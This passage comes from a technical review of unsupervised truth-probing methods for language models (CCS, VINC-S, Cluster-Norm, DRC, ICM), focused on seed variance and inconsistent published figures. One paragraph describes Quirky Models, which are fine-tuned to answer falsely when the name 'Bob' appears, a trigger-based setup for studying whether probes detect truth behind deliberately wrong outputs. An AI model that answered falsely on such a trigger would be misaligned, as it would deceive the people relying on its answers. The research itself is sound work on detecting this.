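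Another of his experiments fits this reading. He subtracted the average vector of the false statements from that of the true ones, and removed the resulting direction from the data. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes dropped to around 50%. Twenty truth-like features would be unlikely to vanish together unless they all pointed partly along that direction. A second commenter suspected that the result was due more to linear algebra than to language models. Roger accepted that nothing in it was specific to neural networks, but pointed to datasets where removing this direction leaves a usable classifier.

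The two readings differ over whether the perpendicular probes give the same answers. Roger reported the probes' accuracy but not how often they agreed, though accuracy limits how much they can disagree. The first two UnifiedQA probes were 92% and 91% accurate, so they disagreed on at most 8 + 9 = 17% of questions. For these datasets, I therefore think redundancy better explains most of the 20 directions. On harder datasets, where accuracy is lower, this limit is almost useless.

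Roger's untrained random probes had high accuracy. Both CCS and supervised probes beat them by more than luck would explain, though the margin for CCS wasn't huge. Where an untrained direction already classifies most statements correctly, runs will reach similar accuracies almost regardless of the objective, so a small spread in accuracy across seeds is weak evidence for CCS.

In his experiments, one probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate probes for each, so CCS had found a feature the datasets share. He said he didn't know whether this feature corresponded to the model's beliefs. He also selected datasets the models could solve, so his experiments cover the conditions in which runs are most likely to agree.

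### Statements and their negations

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried CCS on pairs much closer to its original motivation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". They paired statements about science and companies with their negations and used activations from LLaMA 30b. Their probes consistently reached a low loss, but accuracy ranged from 50% to 57% depending on the training run. The choice of sign makes 50% the lowest possible score, so these results are hardly better than guessing.

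They give detailed results for a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, used in place of a linear probe:

| Layer | Loss | Accuracy | Average score, plain statements | Average score, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

For comparison, a constant guess has a loss of 0.20. In the first two rows, the probe had learned to detect the word "not", so it was right only about half the time. In the third row, it reached a low loss in some other way, but its accuracy was no better.

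Centring would have prevented the first two results if the probe had been linear. But two groups of vectors with the same average can still differ in shape, and a network with a hidden layer can use that difference. A shorter version of the paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, reports that linear probes scored between 53% and 56%, with losses of 0.002 to 0.004. Those probes can't have separated all the plain statements from all the negated ones, so they must have found other low-loss labellings. The companies set had only 550 negated statements, so a linear probe probably had enough freedom to fit almost anything.

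A general lack of information about truth in models' activations is unlikely to explain the poor accuracy, though it could still be the cause in LLaMA 30b. Supervised probes on the same model, trained on other topics, scored 81–83% on plain science statements, so the activations did contain something that tracks truth. But those probes scored only 37–41% on negated science statements, worse than guessing, so what they had learned didn't carry over to sentences with "not". *Truth is universal*, a later paper that addresses this failure, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

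Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that coherence can't identify truth by itself, and they expected the problem to outlast any improvement in normalization. Their argument goes beyond the CCS loss. For a statement x and any property P, such as being commonly believed,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be as consistent as a probe for "true". Requiring the scores to obey all the axioms of probability would exclude some properties, but many besides truth would remain.

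Farquhar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by arguing that a capable model has to represent what many different people think in order to predict what they will write, and that a coherent person's beliefs pass the same consistency checks as the model's own knowledge. Burns answered that there would be few such features and that an analyst could examine each one. Nobody had counted them, and Farquhar and colleagues admitted in their post that they had no solid evidence against the idea. In a poll, five of them gave a probability of about 70% that unsupervised consistency-based methods in general won't be directly helpful for alignment, and more than 95% that CCS itself won't be.

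### What repeated runs should look like

Suppose a run lands on one feature with probability q and on another with probability 1 − q. Runs on the same feature give identical answers, and runs on different features agree on a share c of the questions. Two runs then agree, on average, on a share

q² + (1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q)c

In the company experiment, q was about one half, and c would also be one half, because a probe that follows Alice and one that follows the topic differ only on companies. The average agreement comes to 75%, but any given pair of runs would agree on either all of the questions or half of them. An analyst who compares the runs pair by pair can see that they fall into two groups, but can't tell from the answers which group is right.

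If the model encodes the same feature redundantly, different runs should give nearly identical answers, even where the probes' directions differ. If the probes have enough freedom to fit arbitrary labellings and no feature stands out, agreement between runs could fall close to chance even though every run achieves a very low loss.

When one feature dominates, q is close to 1 and so is the agreement, whatever the feature is. Probes that all detect the word "not" would agree on every question. So would probes that all follow Alice's stated opinion of a film, but about half of their answers would be wrong because that opinion was random.

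## 2023 to 2025: Methods without a random start, and a thirty-seed test

CCS runs can disagree because gradient descent starts from a random direction and many directions achieve a low loss. Several researchers removed the random start by replacing gradient descent with a linear algebra calculation. For a given set of activations, this calculation gives the same direction on every run, apart from rounding and the choice of sign.

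### The direction in which the pairs differ most

Burns and colleagues had already included a method of this kind in their 2022 paper, Contrastive Representation Clustering via the Top Principal Component (CRC-TPC), which splits the questions along the direction in which the pair differences vary most. It is essentially the PCA method that Farquhar and colleagues compared with CCS.

It isn't obvious why the direction of greatest variance should have anything to do with truth. EleutherAI found a connection by expanding the quantity that CRC-TPC maximizes. For a direction w of length 1, let a be w·x for the "Yes" text and b be w·x for the "No" text. Averaged over all pairs,

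mean of (a − b)² = mean of a² + mean of b² − 2 × mean of ab

The last term adds to the total when a and b tend to have opposite signs, which is roughly consistency as CCS defines it. The first two terms are large whenever the activations spread widely along w, even if both texts in each pair fall on the same side.

These terms can conflict. Suppose a typical pair has a = 6 and b = 2 along one direction, and a = 1.5 and b = −1.5 along another. The squared differences are 16 and 9, so CRC-TPC selects the first direction, which puts both texts on the same side of zero.

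### VINC-S

EleutherAI's method, VINC-S, gives each of these terms its own weight and adds two more. The letters stand for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. For a direction w of length 1, the method maximizes wᵀAw, where

A = αV + βI + γN + δS

V measures how widely the activations spread, and N measures how far the "Yes" and "No" activations move in opposite directions. The I term penalizes a direction that gives different scores to paraphrases of the same statement. S rewards a direction that separates the average true statement from the average false one, so it needs labels. Setting its weight, δ, to zero leaves an unsupervised method called VINC. The analyst chooses all four weights.

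An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it is scaled. The w that maximizes wᵀAw is the eigenvector of A with the most positive eigenvalue. The method solves for this eigenvector, so it can't get stuck at a poor solution as gradient descent can. EleutherAI suggests computing it with Lanczos iteration, which usually begins from a random vector. This doesn't bring back the seed problem, because the algorithm converges to the same eigenvector from almost any start, provided the largest eigenvalue is clearly separate from the next.

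The calculation still doesn't determine the sign of w, since −w scores the same. The group used labelled examples to decide which side was true.

They tested the method on Quirky Models, a set of 12 tasks with models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer truthfully when "Alice" does. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder questions with Bob, measuring AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 for guessing). Averaged over all layers in one version of the test, the best weightings reached 0.648, compared with 0.611 for CRC-TPC and 0.63 for a simple supervised method that takes the direction from the average false statement to the average true one.

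EleutherAI called all the effects small and the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". The group had expected the variance term to be useless because it has no logical justification, but it proved important. The negative-covariance term, which is closest to the original idea behind CCS, made the results worse on average across all layers. VINC-S therefore solved the problem of random starts but gave little reason to think that its direction was closer to what a model believes.

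### Changes to CCS itself

Other researchers kept gradient-based training and changed the optimizer, the loss or the data. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that uses VINC by default and also includes the original CCS and an enhanced version of it. The enhanced version trains faster because it uses L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates the curvature of the loss from its recent steps. L-BFGS still moves downhill from its starting point, so there is no reason to expect it to remove the dependence on the seed. The description of the package gives no accuracies across seeds.

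CCS-Lib also adds Platt scaling to deal with sign ambiguity. Platt scaling replaces a probe's raw score s with σ(k·s + c), where k and c are two extra parameters. A negative k reverses every answer. Analysts normally fit k and c to labelled examples, in which case the labels determine the sign, as in VINC-S.

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, by Fry, Fallows and colleagues, proposed a different loss, built from the midpoint of each pair and the displacement between its two members. One setting of the loss's adjustable parameter gave probes with weights very similar to those of CCS probes. Another setting gave somewhat higher test accuracy, which they describe as a tentative result.

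Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, change the data the probe receives. They average the two activation vectors in each pair, cluster these averages, and then centre and rescale each cluster separately. The average should contain little information about which answer is true, because one text in each pair is true and the other false. The clusters should therefore reflect what the two texts share, such as an irrelevant word at the end of both.

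Laurito and colleagues fitted 50 probes in each experiment. On Mistral-7B, with random words added to film reviews, the new normalization raised mean accuracy from 53% to 77% for CCS and from 51% to 81% for CRC-TPC. A supervised probe scored 94%. They plotted every probe's result but the only numbers they gave were averages, which don't show whether the normalization also made the runs more alike. On TruthfulQA, the accuracies varied so much that they drew no conclusion from them.

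The CRC-TPC result before the change shows that a repeatable method can still be inaccurate. Every run on those film reviews would have given the same answers, with 51% accuracy.

### Thirty seeds on nine datasets

In November 2025, Schouten and Bloem measured how much CCS varies from seed to seed across a range of ordinary datasets, which none of the work described above had done. They used activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model, and trained 30 probes on each of nine datasets, changing only the starting point. They did this once with the activations at the answer word and once with those at the full stop after it.

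Three of the datasets consist of simple statements: comparisons, Spanish–English translations (sp_en_trans) and claims about which country a city is in (cities). Amazon and imdb contain reviews to classify as positive or negative. In ent_bank, snli and rte, the task is to judge what follows from a given text, and copa asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an everyday event. The table combines two sets of CCS results from the paper, all in percent:

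| Dataset | Answer word: mean ± SD | Answer word: min / median / max | Full stop: mean ± SD | Full stop: min / median / max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 91 ± 0 | 92 / 92 / 92 |
| sp_en_trans | 99 ± 0 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 100 ± 1 | 99 / 99 / 99 |
| cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 ± 0 | 98 / 98 / 99 |
| amazon | 93 ± 0 | 94 / 94 / 94 | 93 ± 0 | 92 / 93 / 93 |
| imdb | 87 ± 0 | 86 / 87 / 88 | 87 ± 7 | 87 / 88 / 89 |
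| ent_bank | 79 ± 10 | 84 / 86 / 87 | 82 ± 16 | 48 / 93 / 94 |
| snli | 71 ± 14 | 49 / 86 / 90 | 85 ± 6 | 81 / 85 / 93 |
| copa | 59 ± 6 | 51 / 55 / 68 | 48 ± 2 | 47 / 47 / 52 |
| rte | 54 ± 6 | 46 / 50 / 61 | 54 ± 7 | 45 / 57 / 68 |

On the simple statements and the Amazon reviews, probes trained from different seeds have nearly the same accuracy. On RTE and COPA, typical accuracy is close to chance, and most of the spread is between probes that all perform poorly.

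The seed matters most on snli and ent_bank. At the answer word, one snli probe scores 90% and another scores 49%. Llama-2's activations evidently contain information that answers these questions, but a single training run may not find it. Several minimum scores in the table are below 50%, so Schouten and Bloem can't have chosen each probe's sign by taking the better of its two test scores, as Burns and colleagues did.

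The mean and standard deviation are poor predictors of a single run's accuracy here. For ent_bank at the full stop, the mean is 82% but the median is 93%, one point below the maximum. If a third of the runs scored 59% and the rest 93%, the mean and standard deviation would be almost exactly 82 ± 16, although no run would score near 82%. The real distribution is probably less simple, but it must include some very poor runs and many good ones.

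### Two sets of figures that don't match

The means and the ranges in the table come from different places in the paper, and they can't all describe the same 30 probes. For ent_bank at the answer word, the mean is 79%, but the lowest score is 84%. For imdb at the full stop, the standard deviation is 7 points, although every score lies between 87% and 89%. Scores in that range can't have a standard deviation above about 1.5 points, even allowing for rounding.

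The snli figures at the answer word are also suspicious. The mean and median of any set of numbers differ by at most one standard deviation. Here they differ by 15 points and the standard deviation is 14, so the figures could come from a single batch only if rounding had a large effect, and perhaps not even then. Other mismatches, such as a mean of 93% beside a minimum of 94% for amazon, are small enough to ignore.

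Chance differences between two batches of seeds are unlikely to explain the ent_bank discrepancy. A mean of 79 and a standard deviation of 10 would result if a third of runs scored about 65% and the rest about 86%. At that failure rate, the probability of no failures in 30 new runs is (2/3)³⁰, or about 1 in 190,000. More likely, the training or the data differed in some other way between the two experiments. The paper, including its appendices, does not explain the discrepancy.

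The seed spread for ent_bank at the answer word could therefore be 10 points or about 1. The other conclusions are safer because both sets of figures show stable results on the simple statements and the Amazon reviews, and large differences between seeds on snli at the answer word and ent_bank at the full stop.

### What the confidence term does

Schouten and Bloem suspected that the seed problem came from the two terms of the CCS loss, so they removed each in turn. They used the answer-word activations from the five datasets on which CCS had worked well, again with 30 seeds:

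| Dataset | Full CCS | Confidence term only | Consistency term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 66 ± 11 |
| sp_en_trans | 99 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 | 64 ± 13 |
| cities | 99 ± 0 | 98 ± 4 | 70 ± 14 |
| amazon | 93 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 67 ± 9 |
| imdb | 87 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 |

When contrast-consistent search uses only its consistency term, accuracy collapses and results vary widely across seeds on all five datasets. Probes trained with only the confidence term remain accurate on average, but their results become noticeably less stable on three of the datasets.

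Burns and colleagues had included the confidence term to rule out a probe that always outputs 0.5. If that were its only purpose, ruling out such a probe another way should make the term unnecessary. A linear probe outputs 0.5 for every text if θ has zero length or is perpendicular to all the activations. Schouten and Bloem therefore tried fixing the length of θ at 1, removing the directions in which the data doesn't vary, and doing both. None of these versions scored close to full CCS. With both changes, the consistency-only probes scored between 58% and 74% on average.

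The confidence term draws probes towards directions of high variance. On imdb, probes trained with only this term had an average cosine above 0.5 with the single direction of greatest variance, while those trained with only the consistency term pointed almost entirely away from the directions in which the activations vary most. The confidence term pushes scores towards 0 and 1, which a θ of fixed length does by pointing where the activations are spread out.

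This matters because two scores can sum to nearly 1 for an uninteresting reason. Compare two directions for one pair:

| | θ·x, "Yes" text | θ·x, "No" text | Scores | Consistency term | Sum² ÷ total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-variance direction | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.512 and 0.510 | 0.0005 | 1.98 |
| High-variance direction | 3.0 | −2.4 | 0.953 and 0.083 | 0.0013 | 0.02 |

The low-variance direction has the lower consistency loss, but only because both its scores are close to 0.5. It doesn't put the two texts on opposite sides. The last column gives the square of the sum of the two projections, divided by the sum of their squares, so a direction gains no advantage from having small projections. By that measure the high-variance direction is far better.

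Schouten and Bloem call the property in the last column relative contrast consistency, and argue that CCS should have been designed to find it. The confidence term only approximates it, because it favours directions of high variance even when the feature that distinguishes the two texts isn't one of them.

### An eigenproblem in place of a search

Relative consistency, unlike the CCS loss, leads to a problem that linear algebra can solve directly. Let X⁺ be the matrix whose rows are the centred "Yes" vectors and X⁻ the matrix of their "No" partners. For a direction v, the variance of the sums is proportional to the squared length of (X⁺ + X⁻)v. Subtracting the variance of the individual vectors leaves only the cross terms, so the task is to solve

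(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺)v = νv

and take the eigenvector v with the most negative eigenvalue ν. The reason becomes clear if we multiply both sides by vᵀ. For a v of length 1, ν equals twice the sum, over all pairs, of (v·x⁺)(v·x⁻). This sum is very negative when the two texts in most pairs fall far from zero on opposite sides.

The same expression appears in EleutherAI's expansion of CRC-TPC as −2 × mean of ab. CRC-TPC maximizes the sum of that term and two variance terms. Schouten and Bloem's method, difference-relative contrast (DRC), keeps only that term. In the earlier example, the product is 12 for the projections 6 and 2, and −2.25 for 1.5 and −1.5, so DRC selects the second direction, which separates the two texts.

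A second version, ratio-relative contrast (RRC), divides the variance of the sums by the variance of the individual vectors instead of subtracting. If the dataset has fewer pairs than dimensions, many directions can make the sums exactly zero on the training data, so the ratio alone can't distinguish between them.

The table compares accuracies where the methods differ most, with the CCS median over 30 seeds for reference:

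| Dataset and token | CCS median | CRC-TPC | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comparisons, full stop | 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| cities, full stop | 98 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| amazon, full stop | 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| ent_bank, answer word | 86 | 82 | 84 | 86 |
| ent_bank, full stop | 93 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| snli, answer word | 86 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| snli, full stop | 85 | 81 | 87 | 87 |

In the other cases, including everything measured on copa and rte, the four figures are within about three points of each other.

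CRC-TPC's accuracy is close to chance in the first three rows, on datasets where almost any CCS seed works. The information is in a different principal component. The second component alone classifies 97% of cities and 92% of amazon correctly, and the fourth classifies 94% of comparisons. Schouten and Bloem think the top component on these datasets is probably a direction with high overall variance. DRC and RRC do not have this problem.

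On the datasets where CCS depends on the seed, DRC and RRC score between its worst and best runs. On snli, they remove the risk of a 49% result, but both score below the median CCS run, and they differ from each other by 9 points. The choice of formula can matter nearly as much as the choice of seed, and an analyst without labels would have no way of knowing which formula to use.

The results also seem to conflict with those of EleutherAI, which found that variance helped and the cross term hurt in averages over all layers. However, EleutherAI tested whether a probe still worked on harder questions in a context where the model gives false answers, while Schouten and Bloem tested accuracy at one layer on nine separate datasets. DRC may be better at finding a feature that separates the pairs without being better at finding one that still works when the model answers falsely.

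### Flat spectra and the copa case

An eigenproblem gives a list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs contrast along it. If the pairs differ in only one important respect, the first eigenvalue should be much larger in absolute value than the rest. The Amazon eigenvalues fit this pattern. On copa the first two eigenvalues stand out, and on snli the values decline gradually.

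Schouten and Bloem report that these flatter lists of eigenvalues consistently occur on the datasets where CCS is less reliable. This makes sense, since several directions with similar contrast give gradient descent several good places to stop. The pattern is also useful in practice, because computing the eigenvalues requires neither labels nor repeated runs. But the evidence is a visual comparison of nine datasets at one layer of one model. They plotted the eigenvalues for the answer word, where the two sets of figures for ent_bank conflict on whether CCS is reliable.

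A typical question in the Copa dataset says that a bar closed and asks whether the more likely cause was that it was crowded or that it was 3 AM. Most CCS runs on Copa did little better than guessing, but a few reached about 68% accuracy, which suggested that the model had some ability to answer.

Schouten and Bloem looked at the questions whose two answers were furthest apart along the first eigenvector. In one, a host serves dinner to his guests. The answer "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. In another, a man cuts into a queue, and "I confronted him" scored 2.3 while "I smiled at him" scored −2.9. Unpleasant events scored high and pleasant ones low, regardless of which was more plausible. The more plausible answer was the pleasant one in the first example and the unpleasant one in the second.

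The first direction therefore seems to track sentiment. The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS probes. Perhaps the CCS runs that did well ended up near this second direction, though the paper doesn't compare them.

Sentiment occurs naturally in copa because the two possible answers to a question about everyday life often differ in how pleasant they are, whereas Farquhar and colleagues added their distractors deliberately. This is only one example, and the interpretation comes from reading the most extreme questions, without a separate measurement of sentiment. Still, it shows that an ordinary benchmark can contain a feature strong enough for an unsupervised method to find it instead of truth.

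It's also the kind of inspection Burns had in mind when he argued that an analyst could examine a small number of candidate features. Reading the examples was enough to reject the first direction, but confirming that the second one tracked the right answer required labels, which an analyst wouldn't have on harder questions.

Schouten and Bloem also used the list of directions to look for several contrasts at once. They took four versions of each statement about a city, with the right or wrong country and with or without a negation. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones, the second separated them by whether they would be true with any negation removed, and the third by whether they contained a negation. A single CCS probe would have returned only one direction.

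### New questions can still change the answer

A closed-form method gives the same result every time only if the data stays the same. A new sample of questions changes the matrix slightly, which changes its eigenvectors. How much they change depends on the gap between the leading eigenvalues.

Take a matrix with two main directions and eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂, and suppose that a new sample adds a small amount ε to the two off-diagonal entries. The leading eigenvector then turns by an angle φ, where

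tan 2φ = 2ε / (λ₁ − λ₂)

With an ε of 0.5, the direction turns by about 6 degrees when the eigenvalues are 10 and 5, and by about 32 degrees when they are 10 and 9.5. A new sample can also change the eigenvalues, and if the second becomes larger than the first, the method switches to a direction perpendicular to the old one.

A closed-form method should be most sensitive to its data on the datasets with flat lists of eigenvalues, which are also where CCS is most sensitive to its seed. On copa, a different selection of questions could conceivably make plausibility the leading direction instead of sentiment. The size of this effect is unknown because Schouten and Bloem report one accuracy per token for each closed-form method on each dataset, without redrawing the questions. An analyst could estimate the effect without labels by leaving out a random part of the questions, solving the problem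 again, and counting how many answers change.

### How much supervised probes vary

Supervised probes are a useful comparison because their labels specify which feature to find. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers on 11 language models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, the probes reached AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97, and the standard deviation across three seeds was below 0.02 for 10 of the 11 models.

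This result isn't directly comparable to the 14 points that Schouten and Bloem found for CCS on snli, because one is measured in AUC and the other in accuracy, and because the seeds control different things. Cho and colleagues used seeds to change which questions were in the training and test sets, while in the CCS experiment only the probe's starting position changed. The starting position shouldn't affect Cho and colleagues' results once training has finished, because their probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and its loss has a single lowest point.

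The comparison suggests that, with enough labels, drawing new questions from the same dataset usually changes a probe's performance very little. On Qwen2-7B, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.002 on TruthfulQA and 0.016 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The larger ± figures of 0.01 to 0.04 in the paper's main results appear to measure variation between cross-validation folds, not between seeds.

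Probes trained with labels can still be unstable if there are only a few labels. On GPT-2, probes had a mean AUC of 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.11 when given 5 labelled examples, and a mean of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.01 when given 100. Probes can also become unstable when they are trained on one dataset and tested on others. Cho and colleagues found standard deviations of about 0.20 in this setting for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B.

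They also tried CCS on TruthfulQA, where it reached an AUC of 0.54 on GPT-2 and 0.85 on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.80 and 0.92 for the supervised probes. They reported no spread across seeds for the CCS results, and the thirty-seed test suggests that another run might not reproduce them.

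## 2025 to 2026: Methods that search over labels, and attempts to repeat them

A probe derives its answers from a direction in the activations, found by gradient descent or linear algebra. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the label search introduced earlier, instead searches over the answers directly and makes random choices throughout.

### Scoring a set of labels

Wen and colleagues give each set of labelled examples D the score

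U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the mutual predictability. It is the sum, over all examples, of the log probability the model assigns to an example's label when given every other labelled example. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled "True". The weight α usually starts at 50.

The paper illustrates the score with four statements about harmlessness:

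1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (automatic checks of a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must 3 and 4, which leaves four of the sixteen possible labellings. A model that understands "harmless" will find statements 2 and 4 easy to predict from each other, so False, True, False, True gets a high score. The paper gives no numbers for this example, so I have invented the probabilities below:

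| Labels of statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | α · P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The second row shows ICM's version of sign ambiguity. Unlike CCS, ICM can tell a grouping from its reverse, because the prompt contains the word "harmless" and the model associates honesty with harmlessness.

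The last row has the best score even though its labels contain two contradictions. Giving every example the same label makes the labels very predictable, and the penalty for contradictions is small. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so with α at 50 a contradiction reduces the score as much as lowering one label's probability from 0.90 to about 0.865. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so they added a step that repairs them.

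### Where chance enters

The search runs as follows:

1. It picks a few examples, typically eight, and labels them. Chance decides both the examples and the labels.
2. It picks another example, which may or may not have a label already. Chance decides which, though an unlabelled example with a logical tie to a labelled one gets about 100 times the usual weight.
3. It proposes the label that the model finds most probable given all the other labels. Chance plays no part here.
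4. It repairs contradictions. Chance decides which contradictory pair comes first. The search tries every consistent labelling of that pair and keeps the best one if it raises the score.
5. It accepts or rejects the change by the temperature rule described earlier. Chance matters here only if the score has dropped.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, so the labelled set grows by about one example at a time. Wen and colleagues chose eight starting labels after finding that larger numbers caused problems. The search often got stuck when they labelled the whole dataset at the start, either at random or with the model's unaided guesses. With no starting labels, the model had too little context to understand the task.

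Wen and colleagues lower the temperature slowly, setting it to 10/(1 + 0.99 log n) at iteration n, with a floor of 0.01. If the logarithm is natural, the temperature is 10 at the start, 1.5 after 256 iterations and 1.1 after 2,560, so the search never gets near the floor. The chance of accepting a proposal that lowers the score by 2 points is 82% at the start and still 27% after 256 iterations.

The choice of α also affects how much the search depends on chance. Wen and colleagues sometimes reduced α to 20 or 30 because the search was rejecting too many new labels. At iteration 256, the search accepts a proposal that lowers P(D) by 0.1 4% of the time when α is 50 and 27% of the time when α is 20.

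A faster variant of the method, used for the preference data behind a version of Claude 4 Sonnet, starts with the model's own guesses for every example instead of random labels. It then splits the data at random into several parts and relabels each part with a model fine-tuned on the others. The randomness in this variant comes from the split and the fine-tuning.

### Label sets the search can't leave

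Suppose the search has reached the second row of the table, where every label is reversed. Each label has a probability of 0.70 given the other three, so whichever statement the search picks, it proposes the label already there. There are no contradictions to repair, and the temperature doesn't help because it only affects whether the search accepts a proposed change. The search stays in the second row indefinitely, although the first row scores 50 points higher.

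In a larger dataset, new examples can still change which label is the model's first choice for an earlier example while the labelled set is growing. But once every example has a label, the search can't leave a contradiction-free set of labels in which each is the model's first choice given the others. There may be many such sets, and runs with different seeds can end in different ones.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) analyses a close relative of ICM that avoids this trap. The method, Gibbs sampling, draws each new answer at random according to its probability instead of always taking the most probable one. In the second row of the table, it would flip the resampled label 30% of the time. A standard theorem guarantees that the starting answers don't matter in the long run, provided that changing one answer at a time can lead from any set of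 answers to any other. That guarantee doesn't extend to ICM as Wen and colleagues describe it, because ICM only proposes the most probable label.

The sampler can also take a very long time to reach its long-run behavior. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers two questions about which sauce to use, one for burgers and one for fries. Mayonnaise for both has probability 0.3. Four combinations without mayonnaise have about 0.175 each, and using it for only one of the two is very unlikely. A sampler that starts with mustard and ketchup has to pass through one of these unlikely combinations to reach the most probable answer. If each has probability 0.001, the sampler moves to one about once in 350 steps, and about half of those moves are reversed at the next step. Qiu and colleagues warn that lower temperatures can make such transitions even slower. Halving the temperature in this example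 reduces the rate to about one step in 60,000.

Their experiments showed some of this instability. They ran the sampler on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using 100 seeds, each with a fresh set of 100 questions. In preliminary runs, the answers sometimes collapsed and accuracy varied substantially more between seeds. Drawing answers from an equal mixture of the current context and the original one reduced the problem.

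With that change and the best of four settings, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The standard error of 0.80 points across 100 seeds implies a standard deviation of 8 points. Drawing different questions would account for a standard deviation of about 4.8 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of roughly 6.4 points for the randomness of the procedure itself.

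The seeds' peak accuracies averaged 45.9%, and the peaks came around round 20. Picking the best of 40 noisy rounds exaggerates the gap between peak and final accuracy, but a typical run probably did get worse after its peak.

### What the ± figures cover

Wen and colleagues report the following test accuracies in percent. Alpaca asks which of two responses to a user is more helpful and harmless, and "Gender" is the blog-post task described earlier. The comparison labels are correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they come from human annotators:

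| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 ± 0.8 | 78.1 ± 0.5 | 75.1 ± 0.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 ± 0.6 | 92.0 ± 1.0 | 81.9 ± 1.6 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 ± 0.7 | 65.5 ± 0.6 | 65.2 ± 0.5 |
| Gender | 79.7 ± 0.4 | 80.5 ± 0.3 | 77.0 ± 0.0 |

The caption of the paper's main figure describes its results as the average and "variance" over three runs, and the ± figures presumably have the same basis. They describe a model's accuracy on test questions after it has learned from the labels, by prompting or fine-tuning, not the accuracy of the labels themselves.

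Wen and colleagues don't say whether they repeated the search for each of the three runs. If they did, the results suggest that the search adds little variation, since training on correct labels, which needs no search, gives ± figures of a similar size. If they searched once and then trained three models on the same labels, the figures don't measure variation from the search. Even if they repeated the search, three runs could easily miss an occasional failure.

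The CCS figures in the same paper are harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues report 67.0 ± 0.001 for GSM8K, 63.0 ± 0.001 for TruthfulQA and 53.0 ± 0.003 for Alpaca. The GSM8K test set has 2,971 questions, so each question is worth 0.034 percentage points. If one of three runs differed from the other two by a single answer, the standard deviation would be about 0.02 points, so 0.001 can't be a standard deviation in percentage points.

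The ± may be a fraction printed beside a percentage, which would make it 0.1 points. If it is instead a variance of fractions, the standard deviation is about 3.2 points for GSM8K and 5.5 for Alpaca. Because of this ambiguity, the figures can't establish that CCS is stable, especially since Schouten and Bloem measured a 14-point spread on snli.

### Starting labels and collapse to one label

The comparison of starting labels described earlier is more informative because it changes something inside the search. Even entirely wrong starting labels caused only a moderate drop on TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the search's ability to revisit and correct its early labels.

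If eight starting labels are set by coin flip, all eight will be wrong in one run in 256 on average, and at least six will be wrong in about one run in seven. Runs that start with mostly wrong labels are therefore common, but the test that started with every label wrong suggests that they do limited harm on this dataset.

Removing the logical consistency checks has a larger effect on stability. Wen and colleagues report that the best runs are often as good as before but the variance increases, because more runs collapse into giving every example the same label. This collapse was rare on TruthfulQA but almost always happened on Alpaca. Even an occasional collapse can produce a large spread across seeds. If four runs in five reach 90% accuracy and the fifth collapses to 50%, the mean is 82% and the standard deviation is about 16 points.

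Wen and colleagues thought their results looked too good to be true, so they reran the experiment several times on different datasets and tried it with a copy of the data that contained no labels. One co-author also replicated the findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku's base model with separate code. These checks were mainly meant to rule out accidental training on the correct answers. The paper gives no accuracies for the reruns, so readers can't tell how much the results varied.

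### From 75% to 46% with the official code

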